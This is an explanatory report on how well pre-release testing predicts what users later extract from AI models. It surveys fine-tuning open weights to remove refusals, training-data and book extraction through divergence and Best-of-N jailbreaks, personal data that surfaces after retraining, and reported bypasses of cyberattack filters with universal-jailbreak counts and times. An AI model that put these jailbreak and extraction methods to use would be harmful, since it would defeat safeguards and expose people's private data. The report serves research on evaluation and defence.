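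Milder alterations were better at showing which models were more vulnerable. Disturbing the activations, deleting the least important weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text all tended to succeed on the same models as the input attacks. The relationship was weaker for the institute's attack, though it held for deleting weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text. Che and colleagues used four test results to predict the worst that input attacks could do. Letting those four include alterations raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83, or from about 59% to 69% of the variance explained.

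Tests that used only inputs already predicted a good deal. The success rates of the input attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so a tester who had tried one would have had a fair idea of how the others would do. This is some of the best evidence that black-box testers can anticipate techniques they haven't used, at least when the new technique resembles the old ones. But fine-tuning took much less computation, needing at most 50 training steps, while some of the input attacks ran the model thousands of times. For testers with only a week, that difference could matter more than the gain in accuracy.

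These results come from versions of a single model, and many are snapshots from the same training run, so they amount to fewer than 65 independent cases. In a second experiment with nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to outperform input attacks, but the researchers found no reliable correlation between the two methods' results. Prediction also worked poorly across subject matter. A model's gain on one biology test after alteration did not strongly predict its result on the institute's own biology test. Testers who want to know whether a model will give out home addresses should therefore run the experiment on addresses.

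### When users have the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can fine-tune the model themselves and reach the rerouted model's 66% with modest effort. That score is then no longer an overestimate of what they can extract. Black-box testers who reported 28% would have underestimated this by 38 points, however skilfully they had written their prompts.

This applies to strong models as well as small ones. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones and that altering them is becoming easier. Developers cannot take back a published model, since anyone may have kept a copy. Yet Che and colleagues point out that Meta mentioned no attempts to alter the models in its published accounts of red-teaming Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release.

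Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it retrained the larger one to test how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that rigorous testing of open weights should cover the ways in which a malicious party could feasibly modify them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company did this. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

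An ordinary test would have revealed little of what the released model could say about creating biological threats. The model scored zero on a set of long-form questions on the subject because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it hardly ever refused unsafe requests and scored above the expert baseline of about 20% on the same questions.

The fine-tuning changed little in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so the researchers had no refusals to remove, and it failed mostly because of general weaknesses such as giving up too soon. Retraining adds most to a black-box test when a safeguard blocks answers the model could otherwise give.

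The fine-tuned model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on nearly all of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about the same on average in tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even after this training, the model fell short of the company's "High" threshold in both fields. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

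Wallace and colleagues list reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. They had limited training data, gave the model simple tools, and did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets by about half, but this had no visible effect on the model's knowledge of biology. This fits the other filtering results, because a model can still learn a fact from the half that remains.

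The study measured how well the model could perform dangerous tasks, which is different from measuring what information it had stored. Much of the improvement in biology came from training the model to use a web browser, and the information it found online did not come from its weights. The study also covered only two fields, and its results don't indicate how many private addresses someone could extract from gpt-oss by fine-tuning it.

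### The dispute over testers' access

Testers who can only exchange text with a model can't run any of these experiments, which is a large part of the case for giving them more access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that white-box access lets auditors mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it, and that documents about its training help them decide what to test. It also recommends that auditors disclose what access they had, because finding no problems means much less if they could only send prompts.

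*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because black-box results reflect how the system behaves in practice and the method works for any model, however it is built. Che and colleagues' figures lend some support to this. For a model that users can only reach through a chat window, 28% described the risk better than 66%, at least until someone found a better prompt. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being enough.

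Developers risk losing secrecy and control. Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels and describe the risks of each.

| Level | What testers can do | Time | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts, including to versions without refusal training, and read the model's reasoning | At least 20 business days | A dishonest tester could use an unguarded version to plan an attack |
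| 2 | Also fine-tune the model and see the probabilities of its words | At least 20 business days | Probabilities can reveal the model's size and design, and leaked fine-tuning data could help attackers |
| 3 | Also read activations and control how fine-tuning works | More than 20 business days | Testers might reconstruct parts of the model |

Testers who work for several developers could also accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Someone at each developer has to set up and supervise the testers' access, often just before a launch.

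Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this. Testers can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can work on the developer's premises, with temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. Other industries already let outsiders inspect sensitive systems on such terms. Charnock and colleagues support deeper access because these methods can expose abilities that prompts miss entirely. They cite Che and colleagues and a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues that also used password-locked models.

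Outside testers' access varied in January 2026, but they often had only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Some companies had let outsiders fine-tune a model on their own data or see word probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic had shown British and American government testers details of their safety filters. No outside evaluator had yet tested a closed model with full white-box access.

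Charnock and colleagues consider the second level of access something developers can clearly provide. With it, testers could run Deeb and Roger's test without seeing the model's weights. They would choose some facts, have the developer's servers train the model on them, and then ask it about the others.

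## Memorised training text that was extracted after release

Memorised text provides an unusually good record of what outsiders have extracted from commercial models, because anyone with a copy of the original can check whether the model's output matches it.

### The standard test

Reports on how much a new model has memorised usually give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data, then check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. A token is a word or part of one, and 50 tokens of English come to about 38 words. The model usually gets one attempt, in which it always picks the most probable next token. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure as the most common both in research and in the reports that developers publish with new models.

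The length of the extracted passage matters because a model can complete a short passage without having seen it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by giving OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cut-off and 5,000 from after it. When the model had to supply only ten tokens, it completed 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of those it could not have seen. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore due to predictable text. When it had to supply 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

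This is a problem for personal data, because an address is much shorter than 50 tokens. If a model completes "Ines Varga lives in" with "Alder Road", it may simply have guessed the longest street near the building site. Testers can check by asking the same question about people who moved to the town after the model's training ended. If the model names the right street for them nearly as often as for earlier residents, its answer about Ines Varga is weak evidence that it has stored her address.

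### What a single exact attempt misses

The standard test can miss a memorised passage that a user could extract by trying more times. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from the open model Pythia 12B. The model produced the first 36 tokens correctly, but the correct 37th token was only the second most likely. The test always selects the most likely token, so the output departed from the original text and never returned to it. Sampling tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, as many commercial systems do, gave the model a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage. At that rate, a user who sends the same prompt 17 times has a 95% chance of getting the text at least once.

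Testers can find this out without sending the prompt 17 times, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which the model computes in a single pass. This probability is usually small. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of 0.5%.

A test for exact copies also misses a passage if the model changes one comma. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) describe a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that an early Llama model reproduced exactly with a probability of 14%. Also counting two slightly different versions raised this to 36%. For OLMo 2 32B, allowing small differences raised the share of Wikipedia passages that users could plausibly extract from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages that the model would never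 have reproduced exactly had a more than 85% chance of being reproduced nearly exactly. Estimating such probabilities by repeated prompting can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The paper's search method takes about as much computation as 20 attempts, and its result is never higher than the true probability.

Both improvements need the training text and the model's output probabilities, and outside testers often have neither. They also depend on the model continuing the text it is given, whereas a chatbot usually replies to it.

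### ChatGPT in 2023

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted large amounts of training text from open models by prompting them with random snippets from the web. They then tried the same approach on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had not published its training data, so they compared the output with nine terabytes of web text. Only 0.02% of the model's 50 million output tokens belonged to copied passages of 50 tokens or more, the lowest share of any model in the study. The figure was 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation.

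On 11 July 2023, more than seven months after ChatGPT's launch, the researchers discovered what they call a divergence attack. It made the model stop behaving like a chatbot and produce text resembling its training data. Copied passages were 150 times as common as in the model's normal output. For $200, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried. They told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing.

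The output included personal data about dozens of people, such as an email signature with the person's contact details. The researchers used fixed patterns and a language model to search 15,000 outputs for phone numbers, email addresses, street addresses, birthdays and similar details, then looked up each candidate in their collection of web text. They found that 16.9% of the outputs contained memorised personal data. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal data, 85.8% had a confirmed match, so the model had seldom made the details up. A match shows that the details were on the web, though they may have been out of date.

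The collection also missed many outputs that were on the web. The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150, compared with 70 in their collection.

This is the clearest known case of extraction with a technique that was invented after release and needed only the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's testers could hardly have been expected to know the technique, but another of the paper's experiments suggests they might still have learned how much the model had memorised. The researchers ran the standard test on the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them, while GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed 75%.

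A tester who had only the chatbot would therefore have missed nearly all of this text, while one with the less heavily trained model would have found most of it using an existing test. That would still have been black-box testing, but of a different version of the model. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing a chatbot's privacy is difficult without access to the base model, the version that exists before post-training. OpenAI had the base model, but outside testers didn't. (The 75% applies to passages that the attack had already brought out, so it is not an estimate for the training data as a whole.)

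### Estimating how much is left

After extracting 10,000 passages from ChatGPT, the researchers used the Good–Turing method to estimate how many more there were. The method is based on how often the same items recur. If most of the passages found so far have appeared only once, the next one will probably be new as well. More than 93% of the passages had appeared only once, and the researchers estimated a total of at least 1.5 million different 50-token sequences.

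Nasr and colleagues think this estimate is far too low. When they tested the method on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, they had to extract about 500 million examples before the estimate settled. If ChatGPT followed the same curve, it had memorised hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text.

Testing with too few queries can put models in the wrong order. Pythia 1.4B at first seemed to have memorised more than GPT-Neo 6B, but after many more queries it began to yield fewer new passages and GPT-Neo overtook it. A test team with a week and a modest budget could easily have reported the wrong model as the greater risk.

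The standard test and random prompting also find partly different text. In a comparison on a set of GPT-Neo 6B's training sequences, random prompting produced only 36% of those the standard test had identified as memorised, even after several hundred billion tokens of output. The standard test had missed about a quarter of the sequences that random prompting produced.

### A later version that needs the weights

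In *Retracing the Past* (2025), Ko, Billa and colleagues investigated why divergence sometimes releases memorised text. They found that memorised passages in Llama 2 70B tended to follow a sustained rise in the model's uncertainty about its next token. They built an automated search for inputs that cause such a rise, and up to 22.2% of the resulting prompts made the model produce training text word for word.

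Models trained as chatbots were harder to attack, so the researchers first fine-tuned them to weaken that training. The combined method succeeded on up to 18.8% of prompts for the chat version of Llama 3 70B, compared with 2.8% for an earlier fine-tuning attack. The technique is newer than the models, but testers limited to prompts couldn't have used it anyway, because it requires access to the models' weights.

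These rates include any copied passage that is long enough, sensitive or not. One of the paper's examples is the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd".

### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025, using only text. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply roughly matched the original, they kept asking for more until the model refused or indicated that it had reached the end, or until their budget ran out.

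To score the result, the researchers looked for passages that matched the book's text in the same order. They joined matches separated by only a few words and discarded any that were still shorter than 100 words. Near-verbatim recall is the number of matched words divided by the number of words in the book. This measure doesn't count imitation. For example, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the characters and events of *A Game of Thrones* in different words, and its recall for that book was zero.

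The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts before the model complied | Near-verbatim recall | Longest matching passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
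| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Even 4.0% is about 3,200 words. The researchers adjusted the settings separately for each model, so the table doesn't show which model has memorised most.

Harry Potter was also an extreme case. Across the eleven books still in copyright, most experiments recovered 10% or less of the text, and the researchers had mostly chosen books that another model was known to have memorised heavily. Less would presumably be recovered from a typical novel. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, reproduced four books almost completely, two of them in copyright. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and none could continue its opening.

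### Whether the method or the effort fell short

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 both continued the text when simply asked to. This technique was not new, and any tester could have used it.

For the other two, the researchers used Best-of-N, a jailbreak that sends random variations of a request until one succeeds. It was published in December 2024, so it was available before the release of the tested versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025). The researchers modelled the repeated requests to continue partly on a study from May 2025, after both releases, but asking a chatbot to continue was not a new idea.

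Ahmed and colleagues note that the standard test is generally ineffective on chatbots, because they don't simply complete the text in the prompt. Testers who relied on it could have reported very little memorisation in these models. But a better black-box method was available, and for two of the models it cost less than $10 per book. If the developers' testers missed the memorised text, it was because of the methods they chose and how long they kept trying, and they could have found it without more access to the models.

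However, the developers may have found this memorised text before release. Claude and GPT-4.1 initially refused to continue the books, and Google's system sometimes cut off its replies with a notice about reciting copyrighted material. Developers build such safeguards only if they expect users to try to extract copyrighted text. If their tests had already shown that the models had memorised these books, the safeguards failed, but the books are not in the gap as defined here. The study does not compare its results with a record of what the developers found before release, so it does not show whether they already knew.

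GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. When the researchers restarted from the opening of each chapter and repeated the requests it had refused, they recovered more of several books. A tester who reported 4.0% from the simpler procedure would have underestimated how much a persistent user could extract.

The researchers notified the four developers on 9 September 2025, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems three months later.

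### Averages that hide individual books

The May 2025 study, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025), examined 50 books and 17 models. The researchers used output probabilities to calculate how likely each model was to produce the next 50 tokens from every point in a book. The table shows how much of two books lay in passages that the model would reproduce exactly, on average, at least once in every 100 attempts.

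| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The largest models had memorised little of most books, and average rates across the whole collection were low. If a developer had published such an average, it would have been accurate but of no use to J. K. Rowling, because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised Harry Potter so thoroughly that the researchers could make it write out nearly the whole book from the first line of the first chapter. They succeeded on their ninth attempt, using a method of choosing words that users can control in open models but not in a chatbot.

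Testers also could not have predicted the result from the training data alone, because Pythia had trained on the same book and memorised almost none of it. Model size does not fully explain the result either, since the two Llama models are about the same size.

The same unevenness probably applies to personal data. In the earlier example of 500 home addresses, the rate of about 6% could mean that every address has a small chance of being extracted, or that 30 are almost certain to be extracted and the rest are safe. Developers would want to know which, so testers would have to report the probability for each address as well as the average.

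### Text that is memorised but out of reach

Output probabilities can also reveal memorised text that no realistic number of prompts would produce. In 2026 work on valid memorisation claims, Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. The model could not have memorised the newer books, so the probabilities it gave to their passages show how predictable each author's writing is. After removing quotations from older works, the researchers found the highest probability of any passage in the newer book and counted passages in the older book that exceeded it as memorised.

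By this standard, which counted any passage the model would generate with a probability of at least 10<sup>−21</sup>, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. At 1,000 attempts per second, a user would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be reasonably sure of seeing a passage at that threshold. Only 12.3% of the book consisted of passages that someone could extract exactly, with 95% confidence, in 100,000 attempts per passage. Allowing small differences raised this to 18.7%.

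The 68.5% figure depends on how well one newer book represents the author's style, and the method gives no error rate for it. But when the researchers made the threshold 100,000 times as strict, 55.6% of the book still passed. Only one passage of *Killer Instinct*, another novel from the training data, passed the original threshold, so the method does not find extensive memorisation in every training book.

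More than half of *The Da Vinci Code* is therefore stored in the model, but ordinary prompting would practically never bring it out. Testers need to see the model's probabilities, not just its text, to detect these passages. The passages matter only if a later technique makes them much more probable.

### Fine-tuning on somebody else's novels

Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce memorised text even when the fine-tuning material is unrelated to that text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on Haruki Murakami's novels to turn plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books by more than 30 other authors. The models reproduced as much as 85–90% of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had reproduced an average of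 7.4% of each book, with no copied passage longer than 26 words.

The headline percentage is generous because it counts matches as short as five words and combines 100 attempts at each summary. In the tests on other authors' books, about 77% of the words counted as copied were in matches of five to nine words, about the length that produced many false matches in the Wikipedia experiment. The long passages are better evidence of memorisation. In the most extreme case, passages of at least 50 words made up 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

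The models can't have learned *Coraline* from Murakami. The researchers also fine-tuned them on Virginia Woolf's novels, which worked about as well, and on stories written by a machine, which brought out almost no long passages. They suspect that training on text the model has already seen in pre-training reopens a route to the rest of what it stored. (Woolf's novels are all over the web, while the machine-written stories are unlikely to have been in the training data.)

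Developers sell fine-tuning of some closed models as a service, so customers can use this technique without seeing the weights. Testers limited to prompts would have seen GPT-4o's 26-word fragments and might well have concluded that it had memorised little of these books. The second level of access that Charnock and colleagues describe would have let testers run the same experiment.

Testing the base model might again have given an early warning. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B both before and after post-training, and Liu and colleagues tested both versions. The base model readily reproduced books and the post-trained version hardly did, but fine-tuning the post-trained version on Murakami brought it most of the way back to the base model's level. It would be useful to know whether fine-tuning brings out the same passages that stand out in the output probabilities beforehand. If so, testers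 could estimate what a later user might extract without guessing which technique that user would choose.

### Personal data that surfaces when other data change

A memorisation test applies to one set of weights, and developers often update their models. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied how such updates affect the extraction of personal data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a small older model, on encyclopedia text containing real email addresses, each inserted once. They sent the model 25,000 prompts, removed every address it produced from the training data, trained it again from the same starting point, and repeated the prompts. The retrained model produced new addresses, and it took four rounds of deletion before the same prompts produced none.

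The researchers also retrained five models without deleting anything. The models trained after deletions revealed more new addresses every time, so chance differences between training runs do not explain this. Before any deletion, the original model had given the new addresses higher probabilities than the ones that never came out, so a tester who could read the probabilities might have flagged them in advance.

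*The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) had found the same pattern in image classifiers. Removing the most exposed training images should have improved privacy 15-fold but improved it only twofold, because other images became exposed in their place. The paper warns that an audit showing low risk could give a false sense of security.

Suppose testers cannot extract Ines Varga's address but do extract those of ten other people on the council's list. The ten ask for their data to be removed, and the developer retrains the model without it. The same prompts might now produce Varga's address.

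Adding training data can also make memorised text extractable. Borkar and colleagues found 177 addresses that a model did not output soon after training on them but did output after further training on other text. When they repeated the training without text that contained similar names, the model output only ten of those addresses. A company that fine-tuned a model on its own customer list might therefore expose an address the company had never seen, if the list included people with names similar to that of the address's owner.

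These experiments used email addresses added during fine-tuning, and the effects may be weaker for data learned in pre-training. A retrained model is also a different model, so an address it reveals does not count as one that tests of the earlier model missed. Users may not notice that the model has changed, because developers often keep the same product name when they replace the weights. Testers would have to repeat their memorisation tests after every update, including on addresses that earlier versions did not reveal.

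## Safeguards tested before release and bypassed afterwards

Ahmed and colleagues showed that commercial models can reproduce whole books, but they did not establish whether the developers already knew this. Developers publish more about their pre-release tests for dangerous skills, such as helping with cyberattacks. When a company reports that its red-teamers failed to get past a safeguard, it implicitly predicts that users will find it hard too, and users begin to test that prediction on the day of release.

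### What a clean result predicts

Much of this red-teaming looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests. Developers often report the effort in hours. Suppose testers search for 1,000 hours and find nothing. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a steady average rate, that rate is probably below one per 330 hours, by the rule of 3/*n*. If it were one per 1,000 hours, 10,000 users who each tried for an hour on the first weekend after release would find about ten.

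Some testers can accomplish far more in an hour than others. A specialist who has bypassed the safeguards on the developer's last three models might succeed in an afternoon, while most users never would. The total number of testing hours is therefore a weak basis for a forecast unless the developer also says who the testers were, what they could see and what they were trying to get.

### Claude Fable 5

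Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Fable 5 screens for cyberattack requests in two stages. A probe monitors the model's activations in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it on most interfaces.

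Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that a programme inviting outsiders to attack the filters produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Outside red-teaming organisations had not found one for long tasks either, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. Another partner sent single-message requests for help with planning attacks, avoiding detection and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

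Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern behind the order. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards.

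The concern came from researchers at Amazon, who reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

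Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the bypass was minor, and its post leaves out the prompts it gave the weaker models, so the comparison is hard to check. But the security expert Katie Moussouris gave its account some outside support, describing the reported behaviour as the model working as intended for defence (*The Atlantic*, quoted in Willison, 2026).

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Tom's Hardware reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, reviewed the safeguards first. By Anthropic's account, the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.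 If so, their praise included the old safeguards, whose bypass had led the government to act 18 days earlier.

### What Anthropic had anticipated

At launch, Anthropic said that preventing all universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make any that remained slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. So the company foresaw this kind of failure, but not the specific one Amazon reported.

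It is safe to predict that someone will find a jailbreak. By December 2025, the institute had found a universal one in every system it had tested. But a forecast with no date, number or severity is hard to contradict, and this one would have been equally true of a much weaker safeguard. The narrower prediction that universal jailbreaks would be hard to find did better, since Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 by the end of June. That was a weak test, however, because the model had been available to the public for only three days by then.

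Anthropic had also measured the skill that the Amazon researchers later elicited. Before release, its testers ran Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, and it reproduced 83.8% of the known software flaws in a large test set. The testers knew what the model could do but missed a way around the filter. By the distinction drawn in the example of Ines Varga's address, this was a failed safeguard and not part of the gap.

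It is also doubtful that the Amazon researchers extracted information stored in the model. Finding a flaw in a program is mostly a skill that the model applies to the code it is given, whereas an address is a fact that the weights either contain or don't. Fable 5's new filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building advanced AI, so testers could attack them for a thousand hours and learn very little about whether the model will give out Ines Varga's address.

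### GPT-5 and GPT-5.6

Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported about 5,000 hours of red-teaming, and outsiders claimed to have bypassed the safeguards within a day of release. The testers and the outsiders may have been trying different kinds of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, the head of the institute's red team explained that a model can look robust in its system card and still produce embarrassing outputs that appear on social media almost immediately, because companies had invested heavily in defending against a few kinds of request and left others much easier to get through. A bypass claim contradicts the developer's testing only if it concerns a kind of request the testers had covered.

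The record for GPT-5.6 is better because it includes the testers' successes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three separate searches for universal jailbreaks before the model's release in July 2026.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks, then tested the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the success rate for this attack fell to zero. Because OpenAI had just worked to stop this particular attack, that result is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a new one.

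Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the safeguards for over a month. OpenAI says that it dealt with all their findings before launch.

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each one, but the institute expected more red-teaming to turn up similar jailbreaks. This is a clearer forecast than most developers publish, because it identifies the kind of failure to expect and implies that skilled people would not need long to find one.

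The institute had more than black-box access. It could read the reasoning of the AI model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of that model's rules, and the labels that the filters gave to each attempt. Ordinary attackers see none of this. This reverses the situation in Srivastava's trapdoor theorem, where the users have the privileged information. An equally skilled outsider might therefore need a good deal longer than the "hours" the testers took.

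A test after release supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) reported in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model Safeguards* on attacks built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with expert guidance against each of four models. It counted an attack as universal if the attack succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one subject area.

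| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the largest model in the family for which the institute kept finding universal jailbreaks. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had tried to block the institute's jailbreaks by the time FAR.AI ran its tests, and FAR.AI used only published techniques. The institute expected that there were more universal jailbreaks to find in GPT-5.6 Sol, but someone who read only the leaderboard might think there were none left.

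The failures of Grok's and Gemini's safeguards were the least excusable, since anyone could have tried these techniques before release. Their developers may have known about the weaknesses and released the models anyway. Later users will probably need techniques that aren't yet public to bypass the other two models' safeguards.

### How long it takes to find a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute reports how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The comparisons below come from its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), except for the five-hour figure for the slower provider, which comes from the red-team leader's talk.

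| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| A model with published weights and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

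The widely quoted fortyfold increase comes from the first row, which compares only two models. Testers bypassed the older model's safeguards using a vulnerability that was already public, and spent the ten minutes finding and applying it. The newer model required a new attack. The two attacks then worked on 98% and 89% of requests. The increase may therefore reflect one company having closed off the published methods more than a steady trend.

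More recent figures do not show a further rise in the time needed to jailbreak a model. The Decoder reported that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 *New York Times* report published in The Indian Express, says the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. For GPT-5.6 in July, the system card says only that the jailbreaks often took hours. These figures don't show that progress has stopped, because they are for cyberattack requests, whereas the seven-hour figure was for biology.

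The institute also found that differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well the models it compared resisted attack. It attributes the strength of a safeguard mainly to the developer's effort, which is concentrated on a few subjects. Going by the third row, a model whose safeguards take five hours to bypass on biology might be bypassed in minutes on a subject its developer cared less about. Nobody has published a comparable time for private addresses.

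Another reason not to carry these results over to stored facts is that a safeguard that makes large-scale hacking impractical could still protect a single fact poorly. OpenAI worries less about narrow jailbreaks in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker has to find a new trick for each one, the work quickly becomes prohibitive. A person looking for Ines Varga's address needs only one successful reply. With a trick that works one time in ten, fifty successes in a row are practically impossible, but 22 tries give a 90% chance of getting the address.

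### Testing without the safeguards

Testers who can't predict how users will bypass a safeguard can still find out what it blocks by testing a version of the model without it. This is why Anthropic measured hacking ability on Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. It didn't report separate scores for Fable 5. Fable 5's filters had triggered consistently in these tests, and Opus 4.8 answers the requests they block, so Anthropic used Opus 4.8 as a guide to what Fable 5 could do.

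| Task | Mythos 5, no safeguards | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Finding a flaw in up-to-date software that lets an attacker write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Turning known crashes in the Firefox browser into a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The difference between the columns is roughly what a complete bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would add. It is small for reproducing known flaws and very large for writing the Firefox exploits. The Amazon report was mainly about finding flaws, which fits Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same. A bypass that let users write exploits would have been far more serious, and the table shows this without requiring a guess about how the bypass would work.

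Such a test seems a good guide for universal jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute found that the universal jailbreaks it discovered reliably extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. OpenAI's figures of 83.0% against 83.6% are consistent with this. The test overstates the damage from narrow jailbreaks, sometimes by a lot.

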